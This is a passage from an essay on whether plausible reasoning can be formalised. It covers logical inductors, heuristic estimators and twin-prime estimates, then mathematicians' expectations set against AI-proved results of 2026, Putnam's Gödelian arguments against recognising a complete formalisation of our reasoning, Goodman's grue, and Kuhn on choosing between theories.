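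Suppose the reasoner prices both a sentence and its negation at 40 cents. A trader who buys a share in each pays 80 cents and is sure to receive $1. One such mistake costs the reasoner only 20 cents. But if the reasoner kept making similar mistakes and an efficient program could find them, that program's profits would grow without limit. A reasoner who satisfies the criterion must therefore eventually stop making such mistakes.

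The criterion also produces sensible estimates for apparently random facts. Suppose a tenth of the digits of π are 7s and no efficient trader can find a pattern in them. The price of "the nth digit of π is 7" on day n must then approach 10 cents. If it stayed at 5 cents, a trader could get rich by buying a share every day.

Prices can become accurate even before a proof is found. Suppose a slow program provably outputs only even numbers, and let sentence n be "output n is even". An efficient trader can write down these sentences, although the theorem prover may need far more than n days to confirm sentence n. The criterion guarantees that the price of sentence n on day n approaches $1 as n grows. The same holds for every sequence of theorems that an efficient program can generate.

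Sentences about the market itself, such as "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents", create a problem. A share in this sentence is worth $1 if its price is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise. A trader who bought whenever the price was below 50 cents and sold otherwise would leave the market without a stable price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require that the amount a trader buys vary continuously with the price. The amount must then be zero at some price between those at which the trader buys and those at which the trader sells, and the market can settle there.

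They describe a computable algorithm that satisfies the criterion. Its prices converge to consistent probabilities that give every theorem probability 1 and every sequence of symbols at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Levin's Q gives it. This is compatible with the impossibility result of Mercier and colleagues, because the computable prices on any given day may be inconsistent, and the limiting probabilities are only limit-computable.

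The guarantees all hold eventually, with no limit on how long that takes. Someone could replace the prices for the first million days with random numbers without violating the criterion, because traders can make only limited profits in that time. The criterion therefore doesn't constrain how probable Goldbach's conjecture should be today. The algorithm is also far too slow to use.

### Presuming independence

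Mathematicians often become confident in a conjecture because of an argument that falls short of a proof. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) point out in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* that a logical inductor would not automatically respond to such an argument. It would give weight to that type of argument only once the type had a record of good predictions. They wanted a method that could assess the argument itself.

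Their main example is the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. If whether x is prime were independent of whether x + 2 is, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln x)². Adding this up for every x below 100 million gives about 334,000 pairs.

The events that x and x + 2 are prime are not independent, however. If x is odd, then so is x + 2, so both are odd with probability 1/2 instead of the 1/4 that independence would give, which doubles the estimated probability that both are prime. The probability that neither number is divisible by 3 is 1/3, whereas independence would give (2/3)² = 4/9, so we multiply the estimate by 3/4. Each larger prime requires a smaller correction.

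| Divisibility taken into account | Correction | Estimated pairs below 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 334,000 |
| By 2 | × 2 | 667,000 |
| By 3 | × 3/4 | 500,000 |
| By 5 | × 15/16 | 469,000 |
| By 7 | × 35/36 | 456,000 |
| By all larger primes | × 0.966 | 440,400 |

The actual number is 440,312.

Christiano and colleagues start from what they call the presumption of independence, which treats two events as independent until someone finds a reason to think they are related. The mathematician Terence Tao had stated the same rule in 2012. New evidence can overturn its conclusions. For pairs of primes of the form x and x + 1, the first estimate is again 334,000, and the method implies with probability 1 that there are infinitely many. But one of the two numbers is always even, so the correction for 2 is zero and the only pair is 2 and 3. A probability calculated this way allows for chance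 but not for the possibility that someone has overlooked a correlation.

Checking examples provides a different kind of evidence, which can be worse. In 1919 Pólya conjectured that, for every N above 1, at least half of the numbers up to N have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeated ones. This is true for every N up to 906,150,256 and false for the next one. Treating "odd" or "even" as a coin toss for each number would have suggested that the numbers with an even count would eventually outnumber those with an odd count.

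Christiano and colleagues want a program, called a heuristic estimator, that would do for such arguments what a proof checker does for proofs. It would take a quantity and a set of arguments and return a best guess at the quantity's value. It should give constants their actual values, estimate a sum as the sum of the separate estimates, and take proofs into account. Adding irrelevant arguments, or repeating or reordering arguments, should not change the estimate. If no argument connects two quantities, it should estimate their product by multiplying their separate estimates. In 2022 they knew of no estimator that met all these conditions.

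Assuming independence everywhere does not work even for a small logical circuit. In one of their examples, with three random input bits, this assumption gives a probability of 30/64 that the output is 1, but the correct probability is 2/8. The estimate is wrong because two parts of the circuit share an input. Their best attempt at correcting for such correlations often produced "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

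A valid argument can make even a good estimator's estimate less accurate. Suppose that A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and nothing else is known about them, so the best estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has moved the estimate further from it. Christiano and colleagues expect that someone who searched for misleading arguments would usually find them. A verifier should therefore be wary of an estimate based only on arguments that an interested party has chosen.

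They sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find convincing arguments of this kind for more than 75 per cent of the conjectures. They advise against taking the figure too seriously because, without a formal standard, they could not tell how often a spurious argument for a false conclusion would also have convinced them.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If its estimates for some kind of quantity were predictably too low, it should already have raised them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano, Neyman and Xu wrote their paper, has also applied the approach to neural networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output of simple networks with random weights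 by analysing the weights instead of running them on sample inputs. The method sometimes matches the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation.

Training gives networks structure that random weights lack. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC acknowledges that it does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to use such structure. It also accepts that heuristic arguments can fail, but hopes that a better argument will explain each failure. For example, a heuristic argument that treats the primality of x and x + 1 as independent fails because one of the two numbers is always divisible by 2.

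The same essay estimates how many numbers below 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors by treating each number as a coin toss between "even" and "odd", unless someone has calculated the answer. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the even and odd totals up to N differ by little more than √N, about as much as they would with coin tosses. Its proof in November 2026 therefore confirmed that the heuristic is roughly right.

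### Experts' expectations and the results of 2026

AI systems settled many open problems in 2026, so we can compare what mathematicians expected with what turned out to be true. Two of the most surprising results concerned the speed of algorithms. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero. A standard algorithm takes about n² steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no algorithm takes n^(2−ε) steps for any fixed ε > 0. The all-pairs shortest paths hypothesis was likewise that no algorithm takes n^(3−ε) steps to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points.

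Decades of work had produced only improvements too small to change the exponents. Researchers had also shown that a faster way to find triangles in certain sparse networks would give a faster algorithm for either problem. Many came to regard that triangle problem as one of the most reliably hard in the field. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses with algorithms that take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the main algorithm, which solves a version of the triangle problem, and verified the results in Lean. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the work.

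The computer scientist Bill Gasarch had written down his reasons for believing the hypotheses about two years earlier, and published them in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). His main reason was that many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms. He had given the same reason for believing the exponential time hypothesis, which implies that the time needed to solve certain logical puzzles with n variables grows exponentially in n. An OpenAI algorithm refuted that hypothesis too, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. Of Gasarch's four favourite hardness assumptions, only the unique games conjecture survived, and OpenAI's models proved it.

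Failed attempts are strong evidence against a fast algorithm only if people would probably have found one had it existed. An algorithm that takes n^1.9992 steps is easy to miss. For a list of a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2 per cent of the work, even ignoring overhead. The failures were also not independent, since researchers tended to try similar tools. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried approaches like Claude's, but with different algebraic identities. The same failures are better evidence against a much faster algorithm. Gasarch now suggests conjecturing that no algorithm for 3SUM improves on n^1.5.

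In *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Gasarch discusses a version of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour of a set of places. From 1976, the best fast algorithm guaranteed a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. Some people thought this was the best possible guarantee, perhaps partly because they liked neat numbers, and Gasarch says a proof of this would not have been surprising. In 2020 three researchers reduced the 1.5 by 1/10³⁶. Gasarch reports that nobody believes the new number is optimal and that one of the three, Nathan Klein, now favours 4/3.

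Other expectations turned out to be right. The determinant of a 2 × 2 table of numbers with rows a, b and c, d is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, the permanent's formula is also the determinant's with every minus sign changed to a plus. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the determinant grows only as a power of the table's size. Researchers had long expected that no power would be enough for the permanent, a claim they write as VP ≠ VNP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes the proof that Anthropic released in November.

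Here are six statements that most experts expected to be true. The sum-product conjecture is, roughly, that any n numbers have close to n² different pairwise sums or close to n² different pairwise products. It was widely believed but has been refuted for real numbers, according to a post on Computational Complexity (2026).

| Statement | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|
| 3SUM hypothesis | False |
| All-pairs shortest paths hypothesis | False |
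| Exponential time hypothesis | False |
| Sum-product conjecture for real numbers | False |
| Riemann hypothesis | True |
| VP ≠ VNP | True |

If each statement independently had a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance of four or more being false would be about 1 in 800. But one new algorithm refuted both the 3SUM and the shortest paths hypotheses, so these two failures are not independent. Most experts also never stated a probability, so we cannot tell whether they were calibrated, meaning that about 90 per cent of the claims they gave a probability of 0.9 were true. We therefore cannot conclude that experts are badly overconfident.

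The larger problem is selection, since false claims may be more likely to be settled than true ones. A single algorithm can refute the claim that a problem is hard, but proving the claim means ruling out every possible algorithm. Suppose experts believe 100 such claims and 90 are true. If AI systems refute 5 of the 10 false claims but prove only 3 of the 90 true ones, the experts will have been right about only 3 of the 8 settled claims. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems they received before the company's release of 6 October, so the unsettled cases greatly outnumber the settled ones.

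The refutations show that a widely held belief can be false even after capable people have failed for decades to disprove it. They are much weaker evidence about how often this happens, or about beliefs that have other support. P ≠ NP is the claim that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Gasarch's strongest reason for believing it was that a fast algorithm for one particular logical problem would give fast algorithms for all problems with easily checked solutions. He had no comparable reason for believing the three hypotheses that failed. P ≠ NP is still open, and Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

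## Putnam's argument from Gödel that we could not recognise a complete formalisation

Putnam's 1963 proof leaves open whether some algorithm reasons as well as people do. About twenty years later, he asked whether we could recognise such an algorithm if someone wrote it down. He argued that we could never be justified in accepting any formal procedure as a complete and correct account of our own justified reasoning. The argument uses Gödel's methods, so it is easy to confuse with a better-known argument that Putnam rejected.

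### The argument of Lucas and Penrose

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to any formal system that includes enough arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check. If such a system is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, it cannot prove the arithmetical statement that expresses its consistency. In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued from this that no machine can match the human mind, because people can see that the machine's system is consistent but the machine cannot prove it. The physicist Roger Penrose later defended a version of this argument and concluded that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can simulate.

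Putnam rejected both versions in *Shadows of the mind, by Roger Penrose* (1995), a book review. He thought that Lucas had failed to distinguish the ordinary claim that mathematicians' methods are consistent from a very complicated statement of arithmetic about a particular program that is supposed to capture those methods. Someone could be sure of the first without being able to prove the second.

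Penrose argued that no program we can know to be sound can reproduce all of human mathematical ability. (A program is sound if everything it proves is true.) Putnam accepted this, given some reasonable assumptions, but pointed out that a program we cannot know to be sound might still reproduce it. For example, a program as long as the New York telephone book might produce exactly the proofs that people can be persuaded to accept, although nobody understands it well enough to tell. Penrose considered programs simple enough to understand fully and programs too long to write down, but overlooked programs that we could write down without understanding them.

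Putnam also noted that real mathematicians make mistakes and contradict themselves. Penrose replied that they correct their mistakes on reflection. But a program that simulated this would also have to retract some of its earlier conclusions, and Gödel's theorem does not apply to such programs.

Gaifman (2000), in *What Gödel's Incompleteness Result Does and Does Not Show*, draws a similar conclusion. He calls a system recognisably valid if we can recognise that it faithfully represents our mathematical reasoning and that we should therefore accept its theorems. Such a system can't contain all of that reasoning, because we would also infer that it is consistent, which it cannot prove. Some other system might contain all our mathematical reasoning, but we could not recognise that it did.

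### Programs that provably finish

Putnam's *Representation and Reality* (1988) applies this idea to mathematical proof. Buechner (2020) reconstructs the argument in *Using Kreisel's Way Out to Refute Lucas-Penrose-Putnam Anti-Functionalist Arguments*. Suppose a program P proves exactly the theorems that people can in principle prove.

1. Some of these theorems state that a particular program for calculating a function finishes on every input. By running P, an algorithm can list the functions concerned as f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on.
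2. Use diagonalisation to define d(n) = fₙ(n) + 1.
3. Suppose we can prove that P is sound. Then every program on the list really does finish on every input, so the program for d does too. We have now proved this.
4. P proves everything we can prove, so it proves this as well. The function d is therefore on the list, say at number j. But then d(j) = d(j) + 1, which is impossible.

So if P captures everything we can prove, we cannot prove that P is sound. P can still be sound without contradiction. If it is, the program for d always finishes, but we cannot prove that it does.

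This argument rules out a proof that P is sound, but not other evidence of its soundness. Gaifman imagines a program that has proved every major theorem we know and made no errors in the output we have checked. That would be good evidence that the program is consistent. Putnam needed a more general argument to show that such evidence could not justify us in accepting P as complete and correct.

### A sentence that no evidence justifies

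He had already published one: Putnam (1985), in *Reflexive reflections*, applied Gödel's method to justification of every kind. Here P is meant to formalise all our justified reasoning, from evidence as well as from axioms. Given a statement and some evidence, P may accept the statement, accept its negation or give no answer. The argument depends on a sentence that Buechner calls the Computational Liar:

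C: There is no evidence on which accepting C is justified.

If P formalises justified reasoning, we can replace "accepting C is justified" with "P accepts C". Gödel showed how to number sentences so that a statement of arithmetic can refer to itself, and arithmetic can describe what a program does. So C becomes a statement of arithmetic that is true if and only if no evidence would lead P to accept C. Putnam points out that this works for any P that mathematics can define, even if P is not computable.

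There are four possibilities:

| What P accepts on some evidence or other | Is C true? | Does P accept a falsehood? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither C nor its negation | Yes | No |
| Only C | No | Yes, C |
| Only the negation of C | Yes | Yes, the negation |
| Both | No | Yes, C |

So if P ever accepts C or its negation, P accepts a false mathematical statement. Putnam therefore proposes a condition: we are justified in accepting P as a formalisation of our reasoning only if we are justified in believing that P never accepts C or its negation. This leads to a contradiction:

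1. Suppose that we are justified in accepting P as complete and correct.
2. By Putnam's condition, we are justified in believing that P never accepts C.
3. C is the statement that P never accepts C, so we are justified in believing C.
4. P is complete, so it accepts C on our evidence. But we were justified in believing that it never would.

Putnam concludes that we cannot be justified in accepting P.

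Putnam's condition is too strong. A good reasoner can accept a false mathematical statement on misleading evidence, such as the word of an expert who has made a mistake. P might accept the negation of C in this way without being a bad formalisation. The contradiction depends only on the part of the condition about C itself, but that part also needs a defence.

### The later proof

In *The Gödel Theorem and Human Nature*, Putnam (2011) responds to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that people have an innate scientific faculty that works by computation. Putnam considers the hypothesis that a particular machine describes this faculty perfectly, meaning that it eventually prints "p is justified on evidence u" if and only if someone whose total evidence is u would be justified in accepting p.

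Suppose that this hypothesis is true and that some evidence e justifies it. Let G be the statement of arithmetic that the machine never prints "G is justified on evidence e". Putnam assumes that the same evidence never justifies both a statement and its negation. He also assumes that our idealised competence includes the ability to carry out any calculation, however long, and that a proof is a justification. The argument then goes as follows:

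1. Suppose that the machine prints "G is justified on evidence e". The machine is correct, so e justifies G.
2. But we can run the machine until it prints this, which proves that G is false. So the negation of G is justified on e too, which is impossible. The machine therefore never prints "G is justified on evidence e".
3. The machine is complete, so it follows that e does not justify G.
4. However, someone with evidence e is justified in believing that the machine is correct, and can use steps 1 and 2 to infer that it never prints "G is justified on evidence e". This is what G states, so e does justify G, which contradicts step 3.

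The hypothesis therefore can't be both true and justified. Misleading evidence is no longer a problem, because an idealised reasoner inclined to accept G could run the machine and find that G was false.

As stated, this theorem allows someone to be justified in accepting a false account of our reasoning. The 1985 argument rules that out too, if people can always tell what they are justified in believing. Anyone who accepts P as complete and notices that he is justified in believing C must infer that P accepts C, and he would then be justified in believing both C and its negation.

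### Probabilities above one half

Some inductive methods assign probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting statements. Putnam's 1985 paper covers these methods by replacing "is justified" with "has instance confirmation greater than .5", which here means roughly a probability above 0.5. Let H be the statement that P does not give H a probability above 0.5 on evidence e. Suppose that P is correct, and that given e, the probability that P is correct is 0.9.

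If P gave H a probability above 0.5, a calculation would show this and refute H, so the correct probability of H would be 0. So if P is correct, it does not give H a probability above 0.5, and H is true. H must therefore be at least as probable as "P is correct", so H has a probability of at least 0.9. But then a correct P would give H a probability of at least 0.9, and H would be false.

Any probability above 0.5 for P's correctness leads to the same contradiction. The 0.5 in H isn't essential either. If we replaced it with 0.01, the argument would rule out a probability of even 0.02 for P's correctness.

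An earlier result explains why this one is suspiciously strong. Mercier and colleagues proved that no computable probability can be coherent and also give every theorem of Peano arithmetic probability 1. If a correct P must do both, no program is correct, so there is none to recognise. The version about acceptance avoids this problem, because a program can accept everything it can prove and neither accept nor reject other statements.

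A reasoner with limited time, which does not know the result of every calculation in advance, can also cope with sentences like H. Garrabrant and colleagues designed a market that copes similarly with sentences about its own prices.

The same limitation blocks step 2 of the 2011 proof. Someone might be justified in accepting G before running the machine and in rejecting it afterwards, without ever being justified in both at the same time. The contradiction returns if he can always tell exactly which statements he is justified in accepting, but real people cannot do this. So Putnam's theorem holds for an idealised reasoner, but it is doubtful whether it holds for us.

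Putnam distrusted the idealisation. A human brain would disintegrate before it finished proving a long enough theorem, so a real mathematician can prove only finitely many theorems. The set of these theorems also has no sharp boundary, because "prove by any means we can see to be correct" is vague. Putnam therefore rejected the question of whether a computer could generate exactly the theorems an ideal mathematician can prove, unless someone specifies the idealisation. If we specify it with an algorithm, the answer is obviously yes.

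### Can arithmetic express justification?

Buechner doubts that arithmetic can express what "justified" means. He compares Putnam's argument with a paradox about knowledge that David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960. In a simple version of the paradox, D is the statement that nobody knows D. If somebody knew D, then D would be true, since people can only know truths, and so nobody would know it. Therefore nobody knows D. But this proves D, so we do know it, which is a contradiction.

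Montague set out the principles about knowledge that produce the contradiction: whatever is known is true, people know this, and people know the axioms of logic and whatever follows from what they know. Buechner asks what the corresponding principles for justification would be. They can't be quite the same, because we can be justified in believing something false.

The 2011 proof largely answers him. Arithmetic doesn't need to express the meaning of "justified", because G mentions only what a machine prints, which arithmetic can describe. The hypothesis that the machine is correct connects this output with justification. Putnam also states principles for justification, including that the same evidence never justifies both a statement and its negation. A friend objected that people may not notice when they have justified both. But the principle concerns what the evidence justifies, and someone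 who overlooks half of an argument may be wrong about that.

Buechner would be right if justification were not computable, or not even definable in mathematics. But then no program could capture it, so this would not help anyone defend a complete formalisation.

### Evidence that falls short of proof

Buechner's main objection develops a suggestion by the logician Georg Kreisel. In 1972 Kreisel pointed out that Gödel's second theorem rules out proving a system's consistency within the system, but still allows non-mathematical evidence for it, such as statistical evidence from experience with formal systems or a philosophical interpretation of the system. Kreisel thought little of the statistical evidence, because nobody had good principles for inferring from past cases that a whole system is sound. He thought people trust a system like Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* because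 they reflect on what its terms mean.

Buechner argues that people could be justified by such evidence in accepting P, and that a machine could be too. This is a good reply to the 1988 argument, which concerns proof. Putnam agrees that Gödel's theorems do not prevent us from discovering by empirical research which machine simulates our mathematical ability. We could then believe, partly on empirical grounds, a statement of arithmetic about that machine's consistency.

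This objection doesn't work against the 1985 and 2011 arguments, in which P covers every kind of justification. If statistical evidence justifies us in accepting P, a complete P must take that evidence into account. The argument also doesn't require certainty. Step 4 of the 2011 proof relies on one uncertain claim about the world, that the machine is correct, and whatever follows from that claim is at least as probable as the claim. A method outside P could support P without contradiction, but then P would not be complete.

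Buechner also argues that Putnam would have to check infinitely many possible methods for establishing P's consistency, which no algorithm can do. But a general proof can cover infinitely many cases without checking them one by one. Putnam's 1963 proof, for example, covers every computable prediction method.

### Does the argument undermine itself?

Buechner accepts that a human mind described by P could not justify P if Gödel's theorems apply to all our methods of inquiry. But he thinks this assumption leads to the absurd conclusion that we are not justified in believing anything, including Putnam's argument. No method could be proved consistent, so any method that supported a conclusion might also support its opposite.

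The mistake is to infer that a method we can't prove consistent can't justify anything. Mathematicians were justified in using arithmetic long before anyone tried to prove it consistent. Gaifman notes that they take the consistency of their framework for granted, and would reject a hypothesis that implied it was inconsistent. *On Reflection* similarly describes people as presupposing a theory's consistency when they accept it. If the possibility of error removed justification, plausible inference could never justify anything, because it can always be wrong.

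Buechner replies that arithmetic is a special case. The logician Gerhard Gentzen proved it consistent in the 1930s, using a method that goes beyond ordinary arithmetic, and hardly any mathematician doubts the result. We know nothing comparable about P, which nobody has written. But this gives us reason to be cautious about a program presented as P, not to distrust our ordinary methods, which we can be justified in using without a program that describes them. Gentzen's proof also relies on a method whose consistency someone could question, so if we demanded a consistency proof for every method, we would never finish.

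### What we could still learn about our own reasoning

Putnam's conclusion allows that some program P describes all our justified reasoning and that our brains run P. Someone could even write P down. Gaifman compares our position with Spinoza's view that human actions are predetermined, but that people feel free because they do not understand their own nature. Spinoza could recognise this general truth without knowing in detail how it worked. We might likewise have good reason to believe that some program describes our reasoning, without being justified in accepting any particular program as the right one.

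We can also justify formalisations of parts of our reasoning. Putnam thought that Chomsky's school had shown how an algorithm might explain our ability to recognise grammatical sentences. In mathematics, too, we can see that the axioms of Peano arithmetic are true and that its rules preserve truth, so we can accept that it is consistent and add its consistency as a new axiom. We can repeat this endlessly with each stronger system. Turing showed how to go further by combining all these systems into one and starting again.

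Continuing in this way requires us to recognise increasingly complicated orderings of systems as legitimate. Putnam suggests that at some point we might be unable to do so. A single program could then generate everything provable in the systems before that point. We could recognise each of those systems as valid, but we could not recognise that the program describes everything we can prove.

Someone whose methods of reasoning went beyond ours might be justified in accepting P as an account of our reasoning. Gaifman imagines a superior being telling us about such a program. On Putnam's assumptions, we still could not be justified in accepting P as complete and correct, because the being's testimony would become part of our evidence. An ideal human reasoner would have to doubt either the testimony or his grounds for trusting it, even if the being was right.

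## Background knowledge, similarity and the choice between theories

Another of Putnam's arguments against formalising plausible inference does not depend on a theorem. In *Much Ado About Not Very Much*, an essay for a 1988 issue of the journal *Daedalus* on artificial intelligence, he argued that people judge evidence in the light of everything else they know. Nobody had found a single compact rule for doing this in every subject.

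A physicist who tests some uranium atoms can expect uranium atoms to behave the same way in a hundred years, but a sociologist who interviews some people can't expect people's customs to stay the same for that long. Both inferences would go from a present sample to future cases, so their form does not show which is justified. We can tell only because we already know something about atoms and people.

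### Ukuk enters Emerson Hall

Putnam borrows his main example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. As far as anyone knew, no one who had ever entered Emerson Hall at Harvard could speak Inuit. This suggests the generalisation that people who enter Emerson Hall do not speak Inuit. Ukuk lives in Alaska and speaks Inuit. Should we predict that he will lose the language if he walks into the building?

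Ukuk, who speaks Inuit, obviously won't lose the language by entering Emerson Hall for the first time, but counting cases doesn't explain why. Suppose that 50,000 people have entered Emerson Hall and none of them spoke Inuit. Laplace's rule then gives a probability of 1/50,002 that the next visitor speaks it. Suppose we have also watched 50,000 people walk into a building that was new to them, and all of them kept their languages. The same rule gives a probability of 50,001/50,002 that Ukuk will keep his. He belongs to both groups, so the rule gives two incompatible answers.

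Preferring the more specific generalisation, as logicians do when a rule about penguins overrides one about birds, does not help either. Neither generalisation here is a special case of the other, because one covers everyone who enters a single building, while the other covers every building but only people who already speak the language in question.

According to Putnam, Goodman's answer was that the law about keeping one's languages is better entrenched, which Putnam takes to mean that it has more confirming instances, and more varied ones. Putnam asks how a reasoner could know this. As a child, he had no idea how often either generalisation had been confirmed, but he would still have known not to expect Ukuk to forget Inuit. He suggests that people may have an innate tendency to believe languages don't disappear like that. If so, good inductive judgement depends partly on human nature,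 and a program would need some substitute for it.

A causal explanation works better than a count, though it is itself background knowledge. Walking into a building has no effect on which languages people know, and Emerson Hall had no Inuit-speaking visitors because few Inuit speakers live near Harvard. The record of past visitors is therefore evidence about who tends to visit, not about what happens to them inside.

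### Grue

Goodman's best-known puzzle shows that the problem arises even earlier, in the choice of words. An object is grue if it is green and examined before the year 2100, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. So "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" have the same confirming instances. But they disagree about emeralds that nobody examines before 2100, which are green according to the first and blue according to the second.

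It is tempting to dismiss "grue" because its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied that whether a definition mentions a date depends on which words one starts with. Let "bleen" be the counterpart of "grue", with green and blue swapped:

| | Examined before 2100 | Not examined before 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Green object | grue | bleen |
| Blue object | bleen | grue |

Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define a green object as one that is grue if somebody examines it before 2100 and bleen otherwise, so for that person the definition of "green" would contain a date. Swapping the two pairs of words leaves the logical form of every sentence unchanged, so a rule based only on logical form can't favour green. Solomonoff's predictor has a similar problem, because the length of a program depends on the programming language.

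Goodman's solution, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, was to look at how people have used the words. A word is entrenched if people have often used it, or other words for the same things, to make predictions. "Green" has a long history of such use and "grue" has none, so we should expect the next emerald to be green. This differs from Putnam's account of entrenchment, and the difference matters because counting confirming instances could never distinguish green from grue.

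Entrenchment describes our practice fairly well, but a program that relied on it would need a record of the history of human language. It would also need a way to determine when to ignore that history, because scientists sometimes make progress by abandoning an entrenched category, as they did when they stopped counting whales as fish. Goodman's rule also doesn't explain why the words our ancestors happened to use should be good guides to the future.

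### Similarity and relevance

Induction depends on recognising which things are alike, and Putnam argues that this takes more than comparing their appearance. Knives vary in appearance but are similar because people make them to cut or stab, so a system that groups them correctly must be able to attribute purposes to people. A Chihuahua and a Great Dane look like different species, and understanding why they aren't requires thinking about which animals can breed together. A machine might learn "white" from a colour chart and still not understand why people call pinkish-grey humans white.

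The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that any belief may turn out to bear on any other, so nobody can say in advance which facts a reasoner will need. For example, in 1862 the physicist Lord Kelvin estimated that the sun had probably shone for less than 100 million years, because no known source of energy could have kept it burning for longer. This counted against Darwin's theory of evolution, which seemed to need more time. The discovery that nuclear reactions power the sun later removed this objection, so a fact about atomic nuclei turned out to bear on a theory in biology.

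Fodor added that how well evidence supports a hypothesis can depend on a reasoner's beliefs as a whole. For example, a new hypothesis may be simple in itself but force complicated changes to the reasoner's other beliefs. Checking the hypothesis against a small set of relevant facts would not reveal this.

Fodor's description fits ideal scientific reasoning better than it fits how people reason. People consult a tiny part of what they know and often overlook something important. Kelvin's estimate was reasonable even though he could not have taken nuclear reactions into account. A program that matched human judgement would therefore need to guess well which of its beliefs were relevant, but it would not need to search through all of them.

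### Dennett's reply

Daniel Dennett, in *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in the same issue of *Daedalus*, accused Putnam of overlooking the most likely possibility. Putnam had contrasted a picture in which a single master program explains intelligence with one in which evolution put it together from separate tricks, like a tinker using spare parts. The number of tricks may be astronomical, and in that case, Putnam thought, we might never get very far in simulating intelligence.

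Dennett agreed that evolution is a tinker, but thought that the mind could be a gadget, with some elegant general mechanisms and some improvised ones. Biologists have made progress in understanding this mixture elsewhere in nature, for instance in the biochemistry of reproduction. Putnam replied in a note that evolution's many modifications might well be organised in a hierarchy and obey general principles, so the two were closer on this point than their tone suggests.

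Dennett also pointed out that AI researchers already knew about the problems of induction, similarity and background knowledge, and had proposed concrete ways to deal with them. All the proposals might fail, but the way to find out was to "Build it and see". He thought AI's best contribution to philosophy so far was a new problem, the frame problem. A robot rolling towards a cliff may have stored all the facts it needs about gravity, impacts and brakes, but it must find them among all its other facts before it goes over the edge. Philosophers had mostly asked what justifies a belief, and had paid little attention to how a reasoner finds the relevant one in time.

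Putnam considered two ways to give a machine background knowledge. One was to write down everything a sophisticated human judge knows. He expected this to take generations, if it was possible at all, and to produce a "dreadfully unimaginative" system that could not tell when to give up part of its background knowledge. Dennett noted that Douglas Lenat's CYC project, estimated to require person-centuries of work, was already attempting something very similar, and that most leading AI researchers shared Putnam's doubts.

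The other way was to build a device that learned what people know by interacting with them, as a child does. Putnam thought that only this project deserved the name "artificial intelligence". The device would have to understand ordinary language, because so much of our knowledge is implicit in what people say. He knew of nobody with an interesting idea about how a general learning strategy could do this. Machine learning researchers have since tried to find one.

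Putnam allowed that such a strategy might exist. When Dennett accused him of arguing from first principles that AI could not succeed, Putnam added a note denying that he had ever offered an "a priori proof of impossibility". This is consistent with his 1963 proof, which does not rule out a machine as intelligent as a person. The 1988 essay gives good reasons to expect that no short rule will be enough. But a program with a billion special cases is still an algorithm, so the essay bears much more on whether anyone could state the rule than on whether one exists.

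### Kuhn's five values

Scientists choosing between theories face the same difficulty on a larger scale. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), lists five features of a good theory:

- Accuracy: what the theory implies agrees with existing experiments and observations.
- Consistency: the theory does not contradict itself or other accepted theories.
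- Scope: it explains much more than it was designed to explain.
- Simplicity: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected.
- Fruitfulness: it leads scientists to new phenomena or to new connections between known ones.

Kuhn thought that scientists share these values but can still reasonably disagree about which theory to choose, because the values are imprecise and often conflict.

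His main example is the choice between Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the earth at the centre, and Copernicus's, which put the sun there. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Johannes Kepler revised it drastically, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the physics of the time explained falling stones and water pumps by assuming that the earth stood still at the centre. Simplicity favoured Copernicus in one sense, since he could explain the rough pattern of each planet's motion with one circle where Ptolemy needed two. But calculating a planet's position on a given night took about as much work in either system, and astronomers did such calculations for a living.

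Even accuracy can favor each of two rival theories on different facts. The oxygen theory of combustion explained how weights change in chemical reactions, which the older phlogiston theory had hardly addressed. But the phlogiston theory, which held that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, could explain why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do, and the oxygen theory could not. Chemists had to decide which success mattered more.

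Kuhn concluded that there is no neutral algorithm for choosing theories. He meant that many algorithms are equally reasonable and that there is no basis for picking one of them as correct. Anyone can write such an algorithm by assigning weights to the five values and adding up the scores.

### Arrow's theorem

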